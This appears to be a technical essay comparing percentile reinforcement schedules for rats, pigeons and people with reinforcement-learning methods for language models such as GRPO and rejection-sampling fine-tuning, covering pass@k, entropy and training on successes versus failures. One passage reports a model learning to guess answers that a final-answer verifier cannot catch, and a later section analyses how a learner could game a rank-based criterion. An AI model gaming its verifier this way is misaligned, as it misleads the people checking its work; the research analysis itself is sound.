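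Lucky guesses can't easily explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, and on a set of grade-school problems, the base model had given at least one valid solution to 24 out of 25. The trained model's lower entropy doesn't fully explain why it solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one (large k). It still solved fewer when the researchers made its output as random as the base model's.

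Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Raising the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether training on a larger scale would overtake the base model. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did better than its base model at every k they tested.

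#### New solutions from familiar steps

Making existing steps more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem in 12% of single attempts. The full solution is effectively new, even though selection has only made familiar steps more frequent. Similarly, a person's reaches moved to 15 degrees through many small shifts, each within the person's range at the time.

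*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument about reliable combinations of steps. It also reports that training to maximize average reward can make a model worse at some problems, including simple ones. The base model still has to supply the individual steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

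#### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while they trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Chance could account for some of the apparent gains. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is one in 500, it will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

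Most of the loss in pass@256 came late in training. On average across two benchmarks, increasing training from five passes through the problems to 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues blame the drop on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one in eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, the estimated pass@256 for that problem is already practically 100%. More training on it can't raise that figure, but can still narrow the model's behaviour.

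They tested this by training only on problems for which all eight answers had failed, using a rule that lowers the probability of wrong answers even when none is correct. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems the model already solved tended to lower pass@256, and the decline was larger for problems it solved more often.

They then built a method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes and, at the settings they used, skips any that the model solves in at least four of eight attempts. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, but on three of them the gain was less than half a percentage point. On the fourth, a set of 30 competition problems, pass@256 rose by three problems, from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. These results are better evidence that training can avoid the decline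 than that it greatly extends what a model can solve.

#### A small amount of outside help

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are wrong. A trainer has the same difficulty with a rat that never touches a lever, and has to coax it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) coaxed language models with a few worked solutions. They first measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each problem. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256. Next they trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and measured it again. They did this for three rounds in all.

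Across five models, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, compared with 0.5 points below under plain reinforcement learning. The gain can't be credited to selection alone, because the teacher's solutions could have introduced new methods. But the teacher supplied very few solutions, and the later rounds started from problems at the edge of what the model could do by then, much as a percentile criterion moves with a rat's performance.

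#### Weak starting points and longer training

How much of a gain looks new also depends on the model and task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with either correct or random rewards. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 40.8% to 71.0% with correct rewards and to 57.5% with random ones, so some of the improvement evidently came from bringing out abilities the model already had. On logic puzzles, its score rose from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards but only to 10.2% with random ones. Much of the evidence from Yue and colleagues came from Qwen models on mathematics, a setting that may therefore favour the base model. Wu's team did not compare the trained and base models on the puzzles at large k, so the gains there could still have come from rare answers.

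In longer training, progress has repeatedly stalled and then resumed. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs. They penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which helped to preserve its entropy. As training went on, this penalty grew until it held back learning, and sometimes scores fell sharply. The researchers then replaced the reference with a more recent copy and restarted the optimiser, after which scores rose again.

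When gains levelled off in the fifth run, Liu and colleagues doubled the number of answers per problem to 32 and did two more resets, and progress resumed. More random sampling also helped, early and late in training, but by itself it only delayed the loss of entropy. Over all the training, average scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format, and the model often made no real progress on some of the harder kinds of puzzle. The results show that progress can resume after a plateau. Because they are average scores, not success rates over hundreds of attempts, they don't show how many of the newly solved problems the starting model could have solved with enough tries.

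## What the unrewarded responses contribute

A rat that is fed on a third of its trials under a percentile schedule goes unrewarded on the other two thirds, and best-of-16 selection rejects 15 of every 16 answers. Each unrewarded response is a trial in extinction for the rat and can change what it does next, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the rejected answers before training begins. If animals need unrewarded responses to keep varying their behavior, discarding rejected answers could help explain why language models' answers become less varied as the models improve.

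### What animals do when food stops

Extinction makes a response less frequent, but often makes it more varied first. Eckerman and Lanson (1969) had pigeons peck a wide strip where pecks counted at any point. The birds kept to a narrow part of the strip while every peck earned food, but spread their pecks more widely when food became intermittent and when it stopped. In *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning*, mice licked less once they stopped getting sucrose, and the length of their licks gradually became more variable. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* reports that the force of a response varied more during five minutes of extinction than in the last minute of reinforcement.

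Some experiments found no such effect, or the opposite one. Herrnstein (1961) also recorded where pigeons pecked along a strip, and found that intermittent food made their pecks more concentrated. Schwartz's pigeons kept repeating one sequence when food became scarcer, but not when it stopped. The pigeons at Minho showed no consistent change in the spread of their runs, even when food stopped. Making food scarcer seems to have a less reliable effect than stopping it.

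*Stability and Variability in Extinction* (Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs, 2001) reports an experiment in which rats got food for making sequences of three responses on two levers and a key. After the food stopped, the most common sequences stayed the most common, but sequences that the rats had rarely made before took up a larger share.

In Nergaard and Holth's account of schedules for variation, these rare responses are the ones that earn food. They could be just as useful under any rising criterion. Once runs of three presses no longer earn food, a rat has to make a longer run before the experimenter can reward one.

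Extinction also depends on an animal's history. Animals that have earned food only some of the time generally keep responding longer after it stops than animals that earned it every time. One explanation is that an animal used to long gaps between rewards takes longer to notice that the rewards have stopped. Old responses can also come back. Epstein (1983) rewarded pigeons for pecking a key, stopped, and then rewarded a different movement. When that movement no longer earned food either, the birds went back to pecking, an effect known as resurgence. Old responses can also return after a change of surroundings, which is called renewal. *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures* examines renewal in pigeons that had stopped making a learned choice.

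### A policy with three answers

A small example shows what a language model loses when engineers delete its failures. Suppose the model has three possible answers to a problem. It gives A, which is correct, with probability 0.6; B, which is also correct but uses another method, with probability 0.1; and C, which is wrong, with probability 0.3.

The network assigns each answer a number called a logit. To get the probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, draw answers and adjust the logits to increase the average reward. If the model draws an answer with reward r, that answer's logit changes by r × (1 − its probability), and every other answer's logit changes by −r × that other answer's probability. A step size, which is 1 here, multiplies all these changes.

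The table compares two ways of training. One gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other gives 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Training on | Answer drawn | How often | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | A | 60% | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Successes | B | 10% | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Successes | C | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
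| **Successes** | **Average** | | **+0.18** | **+0.03** | **−0.21** |
| Failures | A or B | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures | C | 30% | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| **Failures** | **Average** | | **+0.18** | **+0.03** | **−0.21** |

The averages are identical because the two sets of rewards differ by exactly 1 for every answer, and adding the same reward to every answer has no effect on average. The extra 1 raises A's logit by 0.4 on the 60% of draws that produce A and lowers it by 0.6 on the other 40%, so the changes cancel out. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the general result for any such constant, which researchers call a baseline.

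*Limite 1B* (2026) shows that policy-gradient training with rewards of 1 and 0 changes a model in the same direction as imitating its own correct answers, provided that the current model has just produced those answers. Deleting the failures therefore doesn't change the average direction of the update. C still becomes less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

#### Whether the rarer method survives

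A's logit rises six times as much as B's because A is six times as common. After one average step, the probabilities are about 0.675 for A, 0.097 for B and 0.228 for C. B becomes slightly less likely even though it is correct. If training continues in many small steps until the model gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, B's probability falls to about 3%, and A is 33 times as common as B. This happens even without unlucky sampling, whether engineers reward the successes or penalise the failures.

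Imitating the successes perfectly leads to a different result. A and B occur among them in a ratio of 6 to 1, so a perfect copy gives A a probability of 0.857 and B a probability of 0.143. B has become more common. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can follow either path, depending on how thoroughly the model trains on each set of answers before it draws new ones. (In a real model, answers share the same weights, so training on one answer also affects others.)

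A penalty on C raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so common answers stay common, as common sequences did for Neuringer's rats during extinction. Unlike extinction in animals, however, a penalty doesn't always make rare answers more likely. In the example, one penalty on C lowers B's probability from 0.10 to 0.08 because A gains so much. But if the model starts with C at 0.6, A at 0.3 and B at 0.1, a penalty on C raises B's probability to 0.12. Penalties therefore tend to spread behaviour out when the model's most likely answer is wrong. A well-trained rat is in the same position when its food stops. When the wrong answer is already unlikely, penalties can narrow behaviour further.

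In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in individual tokens, the pieces of text that make up a model's answers. Stronger penalties on likely tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely ones lowered it.

### Where real training departs from the average

If successes and failures teach the same thing on average, any difference in what they teach must come from small samples, outdated answers, limits on updates or unequal weighting of problems.

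Small samples make training on successes riskier for B. B's logit rises by 0.9 when the model draws B and falls by 0.1 when it draws A. The standard deviation per draw is 0.29, compared with 0.05 when the model trains on failures. If a sample of eight answers includes no B, training on successes almost always lowers B's logit, while training on failures never does.

Once the model has stopped giving the wrong answer, training on failures has no effect, but training on successes can still make the model lose B by chance. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of rare correct answers to small groups of samples. It also predicts that more random sampling will not recover a method once its probability is close to zero.

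Engineers often update a model several times with one batch to save computing time, so later updates use outdated answers, which have a different effect. Suppose the probabilities have moved to 0.8 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.15 for C, while the answers still come from the original policy. Training on successes now raises A's logit by 0.04 on average and B's by 0.065, which moves the ratio of A to B back toward the original 6 to 1. Training on failures raises A's by 0.24 and B's by 0.015, and keeps pushing C down however rare C becomes.

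A constant reward therefore no longer cancels out. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a suitable shift in the baseline acts like imitation of the policy that produced the old answers, which keeps the model from straying too far from them. Engineers can instead correct for the change in policy by multiplying each answer's effect by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that these ratios can make training unstable when the policies differ too much, so many methods clip them to limit their effect. Clipping makes training steadier, but the updates from successes and failures no longer have to agree on average.

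GRPO also weights problems differently depending on whether engineers keep only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. If p is the share of correct answers to a problem, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong one −p, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) sets out these values for a closely related method. In large groups, keeping only the correct answers multiplies the average update by 1 − p, and keeping only the wrong ones multiplies it by p. The correct answers therefore have nine times as much effect as the wrong ones on a problem that the model solves one time in ten, and one-ninth as much on a problem that it solves nine times in ten.

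*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the basic argument with fresh answers for every update and a constant baseline. Models learned from either 8 or 1,024 science examples. Training on successes and training on failures each produced pass@1 scores comparable to ordinary GRPO's, as expected from the equal averages. Pass@1 doesn't measure whether the models' answers stayed equally varied.

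### Models trained only on successes or only on failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found larger differences in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. They use "negative reinforcement" to mean lowering the probability of wrong answers, whereas in psychology it means strengthening a response by removing something unpleasant. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems and then learned from them in smaller batches, so later updates used answers from a slightly earlier version of the model.

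The table gives scores in percent on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of their usual weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

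Training on successes alone and training on failures alone improved the typical answer by similar amounts. The MATH scores differed much more at pass@256, where the model trained on successes scored almost six points below its starting level. The AIME differences at pass@256 amount to only a few problems. Entropy fell quickly when the model trained on successes and stayed close to its original level when it trained on failures. This pattern would be expected if small samples were removing rare correct methods, but the experiment did not separate that cause from the reuse of batches.

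The second model, Qwen3-4B, can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on failures raised its MATH pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with the mode on. Training on successes did not improve the score. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalties on wrong answers were enough to make the model use it.

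#### When the model has little to fall back on

In later experiments, the result held only for certain models and tasks. Tang and colleagues trained three models on successes, on failures or on both. When trained on failures alone, only Qwen2.5-7B-Math matched the pass@32 it reached with ordinary training. A second model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, got worse when trained on successes alone or on failures alone.

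When the third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on successes alone, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem, which a verifier that checks only the final answer can't detect. When it trained on failures alone, its scores fluctuated and it eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens and towards irrelevant ones. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving successes half as much weight as failures produced the best validation results.

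Wu and colleagues found that the model's starting ability matters. They removed either the correct or the wrong answers from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and left the other settings unchanged. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Model and task | Before training | Both | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
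| Qwen2.5, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

A penalty moves probability to the model's other likely answers. Many of those were correct in mathematics, but almost all were wrong on the puzzles. Unequal weighting probably added to the problem. For a puzzle that a model solves 2% of the time, the formula above gives the failures about a fiftieth of the effect of the successes. Failures-only training kept Qwen's entropy higher on the puzzles, but the extra variety did not help the model solve them.

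Some failures also seem more useful than others. Xiong and colleagues started with a simple policy-gradient method that gave 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. With a small Llama model, it averaged 24.2% on three mathematics benchmarks, while their best method that used only correct answers averaged 27.6%. When they dropped every problem whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, the first method's average rose to 28.5%, about the same as GRPO. Dropping the problems with only wrong answers accounted for most of the improvement in training reward. When all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, training on them lowers the probability of everything the model has just tried without giving it a better answer to imitate.

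Chen and colleagues, by contrast, raised pass@256 on harder benchmarks by training only on problems of this kind. Xiong's team measured average success, so both results can be true if these penalties help a model explore but make its typical answer less reliable. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns more from near misses than from random wrong answers, which could also affect the outcome.

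#### A model that judges computer programs

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) shows the clearest advantage for keeping failures. The researchers trained models to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. Random guessing would succeed 32.1% of the time. The next table gives average accuracy for models with 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct choices |
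|---|---|
| All successes | 51.2% |
| All successes, with corrections for policy changes and clipping | 60.4% |
| At most five successes per problem | 67.2% |
| GRPO, with successes and failures | 80.5% |

Each model drew 16 answers per problem, so a problem it had mastered could add 16 training examples, while a hard one might add only one. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the low score in the first row to overfitting to the easy problems. Limiting each problem to five successes recovered 16 points, more than half of the gap to GRPO. Much of the gap therefore came from how the successes were spread across problems, which engineers can change without using any failures.

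The remaining 13 points are harder to explain. The researchers collected new answers after every update, so outdated samples are an unlikely cause. But GRPO also weighted problems differently, used a lower learning rate and penalised answers in the wrong format. The format penalty matters most for the smallest models, which have 1.5 billion parameters. At that size, only 73% of the answers from the successes-only version contained a readable choice, compared with 99% for GRPO. At 14 billion parameters both figures were above 95%, so formatting can't explain the gap there.

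On lists where the wrong programs were nearly correct, the larger models scored almost the same with successes only (65.2%) as with GRPO (66.8%). With Olmo3-7B, a model from another family, the overall gap was about five points. Venkatkrishna and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their experiments with different random seeds, so chance may account for some of these differences.

#### Questions without a single right answer

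Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, extended the comparison to open-ended medical questions. They counted an answer as a success if its score was at least the average for its group. On one test set, an AI judge scored the model trained on successes at 0.783, GRPO at 0.649 and the model trained on failures at 0.544. But when the researchers compared answers with a reference text, the model trained on failures scored higher than the model trained on successes, by 0.194 to 0.147 on overlap in wording and by 0.792 to 0.688 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

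The similarity scores measure how closely an answer matches a reference. Zeng and colleagues take higher scores as a sign of greater variety, but a model that always gave the same good answer could also score well. Entropy is more direct evidence of variety, and, as in the mathematics experiments, it fell with successes and stayed higher with failures.

The researchers also varied the weight given to each half. On a second test set, the best results came from giving failures five times as much weight as successes. For this comparison, they reported only the two similarity measures, which already favoured failures, and not the judge's scores.

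### When a rewarded answer stops paying

Extinction in animals suggests that if engineers stop rewarding an answer they trained a model to give, the model's answers might become more varied, the trained answer might persist, and earlier answers might return. Whether any of this happens depends on the training method.

Suppose a model almost always gives answer A, and engineers decide that A no longer counts as correct. If all eight of the model's sampled answers are A, rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no correct answer to train on, and GRPO assigns all eight an advantage of zero. Neither method changes the model in response to that problem, whereas a rat that fails eight times in a row may try something else. Only a method that penalises wrong answers outright, like failures-only training with rewards of −1, would make A less likely. Since A is the model's most likely answer, those penalties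 should also make its answers more varied.

Persistence would have a different cause in such a model. Each time the model draws A, the penalty lowers A's logit by 1 minus A's probability, which is 0.4 if the probability is 0.6 but only 0.01 if it is 0.99. A narrower policy therefore changes more slowly, so rewarding A steadily until the model gives almost no other answer should make A harder to remove. Animals tend to show the opposite pattern, giving up sooner if they were rewarded every time.

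The same arithmetic could bring back old answers. Suppose later training replaces A with B and then stops rewarding B too. Penalties on B raise the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so A recovers if it is still more likely than the other alternatives to B. This would look like resurgence in Epstein's pigeons, but in the three-answer model A's past rewards help it only through the probability it still has. In a full network, traces of earlier training in the shared weights might also help A return.

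None of these changes can happen once engineers freeze the weights. If a user rejects an answer ten times, the model is still just as likely to give it to the next person who asks the same question. Within one conversation, the complaints become part of the text the model responds to, so its next answer may well differ, but the effect ends when a new conversation starts without that text.

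## What happens when the criterion follows the learner

A criterion that follows the learner keeps rewards frequent. Suppose a rat's lever presses average 0.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If only presses of at least a full second earned food, the rat would earn food about six times in 1,000 presses and might stop pressing before it learned to press longer. With w = 0.4, the criterion starts near 0.55 seconds, and about four presses in ten earn food from the first day.

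However, the reward no longer shows how good the behaviour is. A rat that presses for half a second and one that presses for five seconds both earn food 40% of the time. In the first pedometer trial, people with percentile goals met most of them but reached 10,000 steps no more often than people with the fixed goal.

A learner that gets worse also returns to its earlier reward rate. With m = 19 and w = 0.4, a press must last longer than 12 of the previous 19 to earn food. If a rat's presses suddenly drop from around two seconds to around one, the first 12 short presses earn nothing because the memory still holds too many of the longer ones. By the twentieth, the memory holds only short presses, and the rat again earns food four times in ten.

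A trainer can limit this by setting a floor. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reproduces the abstract of a 2022 study by Kwak and colleagues, who combined a percentile schedule with feedback and lower limits on changes in the criterion. Time on task rose from 32% to 68% among children with developmental disabilities. The children got all three components together, so the study can't show how much the limits helped.

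### How far back to look

The choice of m involves a trade-off between a noisy criterion and an outdated one. If the learner's behaviour isn't changing, the share of its responses that would beat the current criterion averages w, but varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of

√( w(1 − w) / (m + 2) )

With w = 0.4 and m = 4, that is 20 percentage points, so 20% of presses might meet the criterion at one time and 60% at another. A longer memory gives a steadier criterion, but the responses in it are older, with an average age of (m + 1)/2 responses.

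The table shows both effects for w = 0.4. The last two columns are for learners whose average rises or falls by 0.02 standard deviations per response, which adds up to two standard deviations over 100 responses.

| m | Noise in the share that qualifies | Average age of stored responses | Rewards while improving | Rewards while declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 points | 2.5 | 42% | 38% |
| 19 | 11 points | 10 | 48% | 33% |
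| 99 | 5 points | 50 | 76% | 10% |

With the shortest memory, a declining learner earns almost as much as an improving one. With the longest memory, the improving learner earns clearly more, but its share is nearly twice what was intended, which brings back Platt's problem.

In *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin (2007) measured how long four students stayed engaged in schoolwork, first without the schedule and then with it. They varied m, the number of observations that set the criterion, and the schedule worked best with a relatively large m of 20. This fits the calculation, in which 19 is a reasonable compromise, but four students can't establish a general rule. The best value also depends on how quickly behaviour changes between observations, which can be far apart or close together: nine daily step counts cover more than a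 week, while 24 runs by a rat cover a quarter of a session.

Some teachers reward pupils only for beating a personal best, which amounts to a percentile schedule that requires each attempt to beat all earlier ones. A pupil who is getting worse then earns nothing, and one whose performance is steady earns rewards less and less often. The steady pupil's nth attempt is a record with probability 1/n, so they can expect about 2.9 records in the first ten attempts and only 2.3 in the next 90.

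There is little evidence on the best w for people. Bakken (2001), in *The Efficacy of Reinforcement Schedules and Knowledge of Results*, had 16 students press a key as soon as they heard a beep. Five saw a message of praise when they beat the median of their last 40 reaction times, and five saw it only when their reaction time was in the fastest 10%. The other six got no feedback. Reaction times averaged 215 milliseconds in the median group, 183 in the 10% group and 206 in the group without feedback, and the differences were not statistically significant. One slow participant probably raised the median group's average. Reaction times did not change significantly over the three days either, so there may have been little to shape.

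### Earning more by starting again

A learner can raise its share of rewards without improving. With m = 20 and w = 0.4, k is 12.6, which rounds to 13. Suppose the learner's responses increase in size from 1 to 40 in steps of 1, then start again at 1.

The response of size 1 follows 20 responses of sizes 21 to 40 and beats none of them. The response of size 10 beats the nine before it, but not the 11 left from the previous round. From size 14 onwards, every response beats at least 13 of the last 20, so the learner earns a reward on 27 of 40 trials, or 68%.

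The same 40 responses in random order would earn about 16 rewards. The average response is 20.5 in every round, so the extra rewards come entirely from the order. With rounds of 100 steps, the learner would earn 87 rewards in 100 trials. The schedule uses only ranks, so the steps can be tiny. Presses that lengthen from 0.50 to 0.89 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds earn as much as presses that lengthen from 1 to 40 seconds.

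This sequence breaks the schedule's assumption that successive responses are independent draws from one distribution, because a response's place in the round determines its rank.

A learner can produce such a pattern without planning it. The Minho pigeon that earned food on 68% of its runs lengthened them during each session, possibly because it was warming up. An experimenter can detect the problem by checking whether the share of rewarded responses stays near w.

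### Comparing answers written at the same time

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with one another, which also controls for the prompt's difficulty, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. A percentile schedule that ranked each answer against the model's stored scores on other prompts would mostly reward answers to easy prompts.

The model writes every answer in a group with the same weights, and the answers have no order, so a rising sequence like the one above can't occur within a group.

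How much information the relative comparison loses depends on the scoring. If a reward model scores four answers 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, they get the same advantages as if it had scored them 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The best answer gets +1.73 in both cases, however poor it is. With a right-or-wrong verifier, only a correct answer can be above average, so the sign of the advantage still depends on an absolute standard and only its size is relative.

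A pigeon that earns food for repeating itself, as in Machado's pilot work, can still receive its share despite constant ties, but GRPO learns nothing from a group of tied answers. If each of G answers is correct with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If p is the chance that an answer is correct, the chance that eight answers are all correct or all wrong is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 85% when p is 0.02. So on the hardest prompts, GRPO lacks the main advantage of a percentile schedule, which is that some responses always meet the criterion.

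Engineers often discard these prompts, as DAPO does. GRESO avoids some of the wasted sampling by predicting from each prompt's past rewards which groups will have identical scores, then skipping those prompts. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) included GRESO in a comparison using small models. In three settings, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training on the full set of prompts. Repeated runs of the same method also differed by that much.

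### A quantile instead of the average

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group average in GRPO with a quantile, which makes GRPO look more like a percentile schedule. The baseline is the lowest score such that at least a share K of the group scores at or below it. When answers are scored 0 for wrong and 1 for right, the baseline is 0 if the share of correct answers is at most 1 − K, and 1 if it is higher.

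The table gives the advantages for groups of eight answers with K = 0.4, the usual setting in their experiments.

| Group | Average: correct answers | Average: wrong answers | Quantile: correct answers | Quantile: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 correct | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.31 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 correct | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.31 |

On hard prompts, the model learns only from its rare successes, and on easy ones only from its remaining failures. Nearly all the scores are tied, so the quantile doesn't fix the share of answers that earn a reward the way it would in a percentile schedule. About 80% of answers in the experiments had an advantage of zero.

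The quantile was meant to prevent a sudden rise in entropy. In an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DAPO, entropy rose sharply early on, mostly because of answers with negative advantages, and accuracy later stopped improving. The quantile kept entropy steadier and raised single-attempt accuracy from 39.7% to 48.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 32.7% to 34.9% on AIME 2025. Pass@16 rose by about one percentage point or less on both, so the gain was mainly in the typical answer.

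It is less clear why the quantile helped, because it doesn't change the average update when the answers are fresh and the groups are large. If a policy has one correct and one wrong answer, both baselines raise the correct answer's logit by 0.43 on average for either group in the table, for the same reason that training on successes and training on failures had equal averages in the three-answer model. Wu and colleagues proved that the quantile limits changes in entropy, but their calculation leaves out how drawing one answer moves the logits of the others. When those logit changes are included, the baseline cancels out on average.

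The benefit probably comes from small groups, reused answers or clipping. One of their experiments suggests it is clipping. When they allowed large increases in a token's probability, removing the penalties on hard prompts was enough to match most of the gain. When they capped the increases more tightly, removing the rewards on easy prompts mattered more.

### Why questions at 50% success give the largest updates

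Engineers can also change the questions as the model improves. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* that, under certain assumptions, a question produces the largest updates when the model answers it correctly half the time.

They start with G independent answers to one question, each correct with probability p. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The reward has a variance of p(1 − p). Subtracting the average reduces this by a factor of 1 − 1/G, because each answer is itself part of the average. The expected squared size of the update is then proportional to

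p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G)

This is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 2.8 times as large as at p = 0.1.

To get from advantages to updates, the proof also makes assumptions about each answer's gradient, the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely. The gradients must be independent of one another, average to zero, be limited in size and be almost unrelated to the advantages. In two checks on real models, the term dropped under this last assumption was about 8% of the main term. The proof also leaves out clipping and any penalty for moving away from a reference model.

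That assumption also limits what the theorem means, because if gradients and advantages were unrelated, the updates would average zero and the model would learn nothing. The formula therefore mostly measures the size of random updates, not how useful they are. The policy with one correct and one wrong answer provides better support. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct answer's logit rises by p(1 − p) on average, which also peaks at one half.

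Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, makes the peak much flatter. The squared advantages in any group with mixed scores then average exactly 1, so only groups with identical scores reduce the expected value. With eight answers per group, the expected value is 0.99 at p = 0.5 and 0.57 at p = 0.1.

Sun and colleagues used the result to choose training questions. Every two steps, they had the model answer 256 sample questions, estimated the difficulty of the rest from their similarity to these, and favoured questions they predicted the model would fail about half the time. Across six combinations of model and dataset, this method took 13% to 57% fewer steps to match the final accuracy of 60 steps of ordinary GRPO. Reusing recent answers also cut the time per step by 11% to 13%. In a separate comparison, their selection did better than a fixed order from easy to hard.

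These results concern how quickly average accuracy improves. They don't show that half-solved questions are best for extending what a model can solve. The gains in pass@256 that Chen and colleagues found came from concentrating on questions with few or no successes.

A curriculum that adjusts question difficulty to the model keeps success frequent without changing what counts as correct. But engineers can't learn much about the model's ability from a success rate near one half during training, because a model that got worse would receive easier questions, so they need a fixed test to measure progress.

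### Whether a model could exploit a lasting criterion

An adaptive curriculum carries a criterion from one training step to the next, so a model's answers now can affect how easily it succeeds later. Running baselines do this too. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) contrasts such lasting estimates with GRPO's groups, which add to the cost of generating answers and make parallel computers wait for one another. The method keeps a running average V of past rewards for each prompt. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) gives its update after a new reward r:

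V ← V + η(r − V), with η = 1/(ρN + 1)

The advantage is r minus the old V, N is a discounted count of past observations, and ρ shrinks as the policy changes. If N is 9 and the policy hasn't changed, ρ is 1 and the new reward has a weight of 0.10. If the policy has changed enough to halve ρ, the weight is 0.18. The method therefore gives past observations less weight when behaviour changes quickly, whereas an experimenter using a percentile schedule usually has to fix m in advance.

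Rising and starting again would bring no net gain under a simple running average. If η is constant, each advantage equals the change in V divided by η. The advantages over a whole round therefore add up to the total change in V divided by η, which is zero if V ends where it began. The learner gets many positive advantages on the way up and loses them all after the drop. A percentile schedule allows the trick because a response that falls far short costs no more than one that narrowly fails. (With a changing η, or after rescaling the advantages across a batch, the sum need not be exactly zero.)

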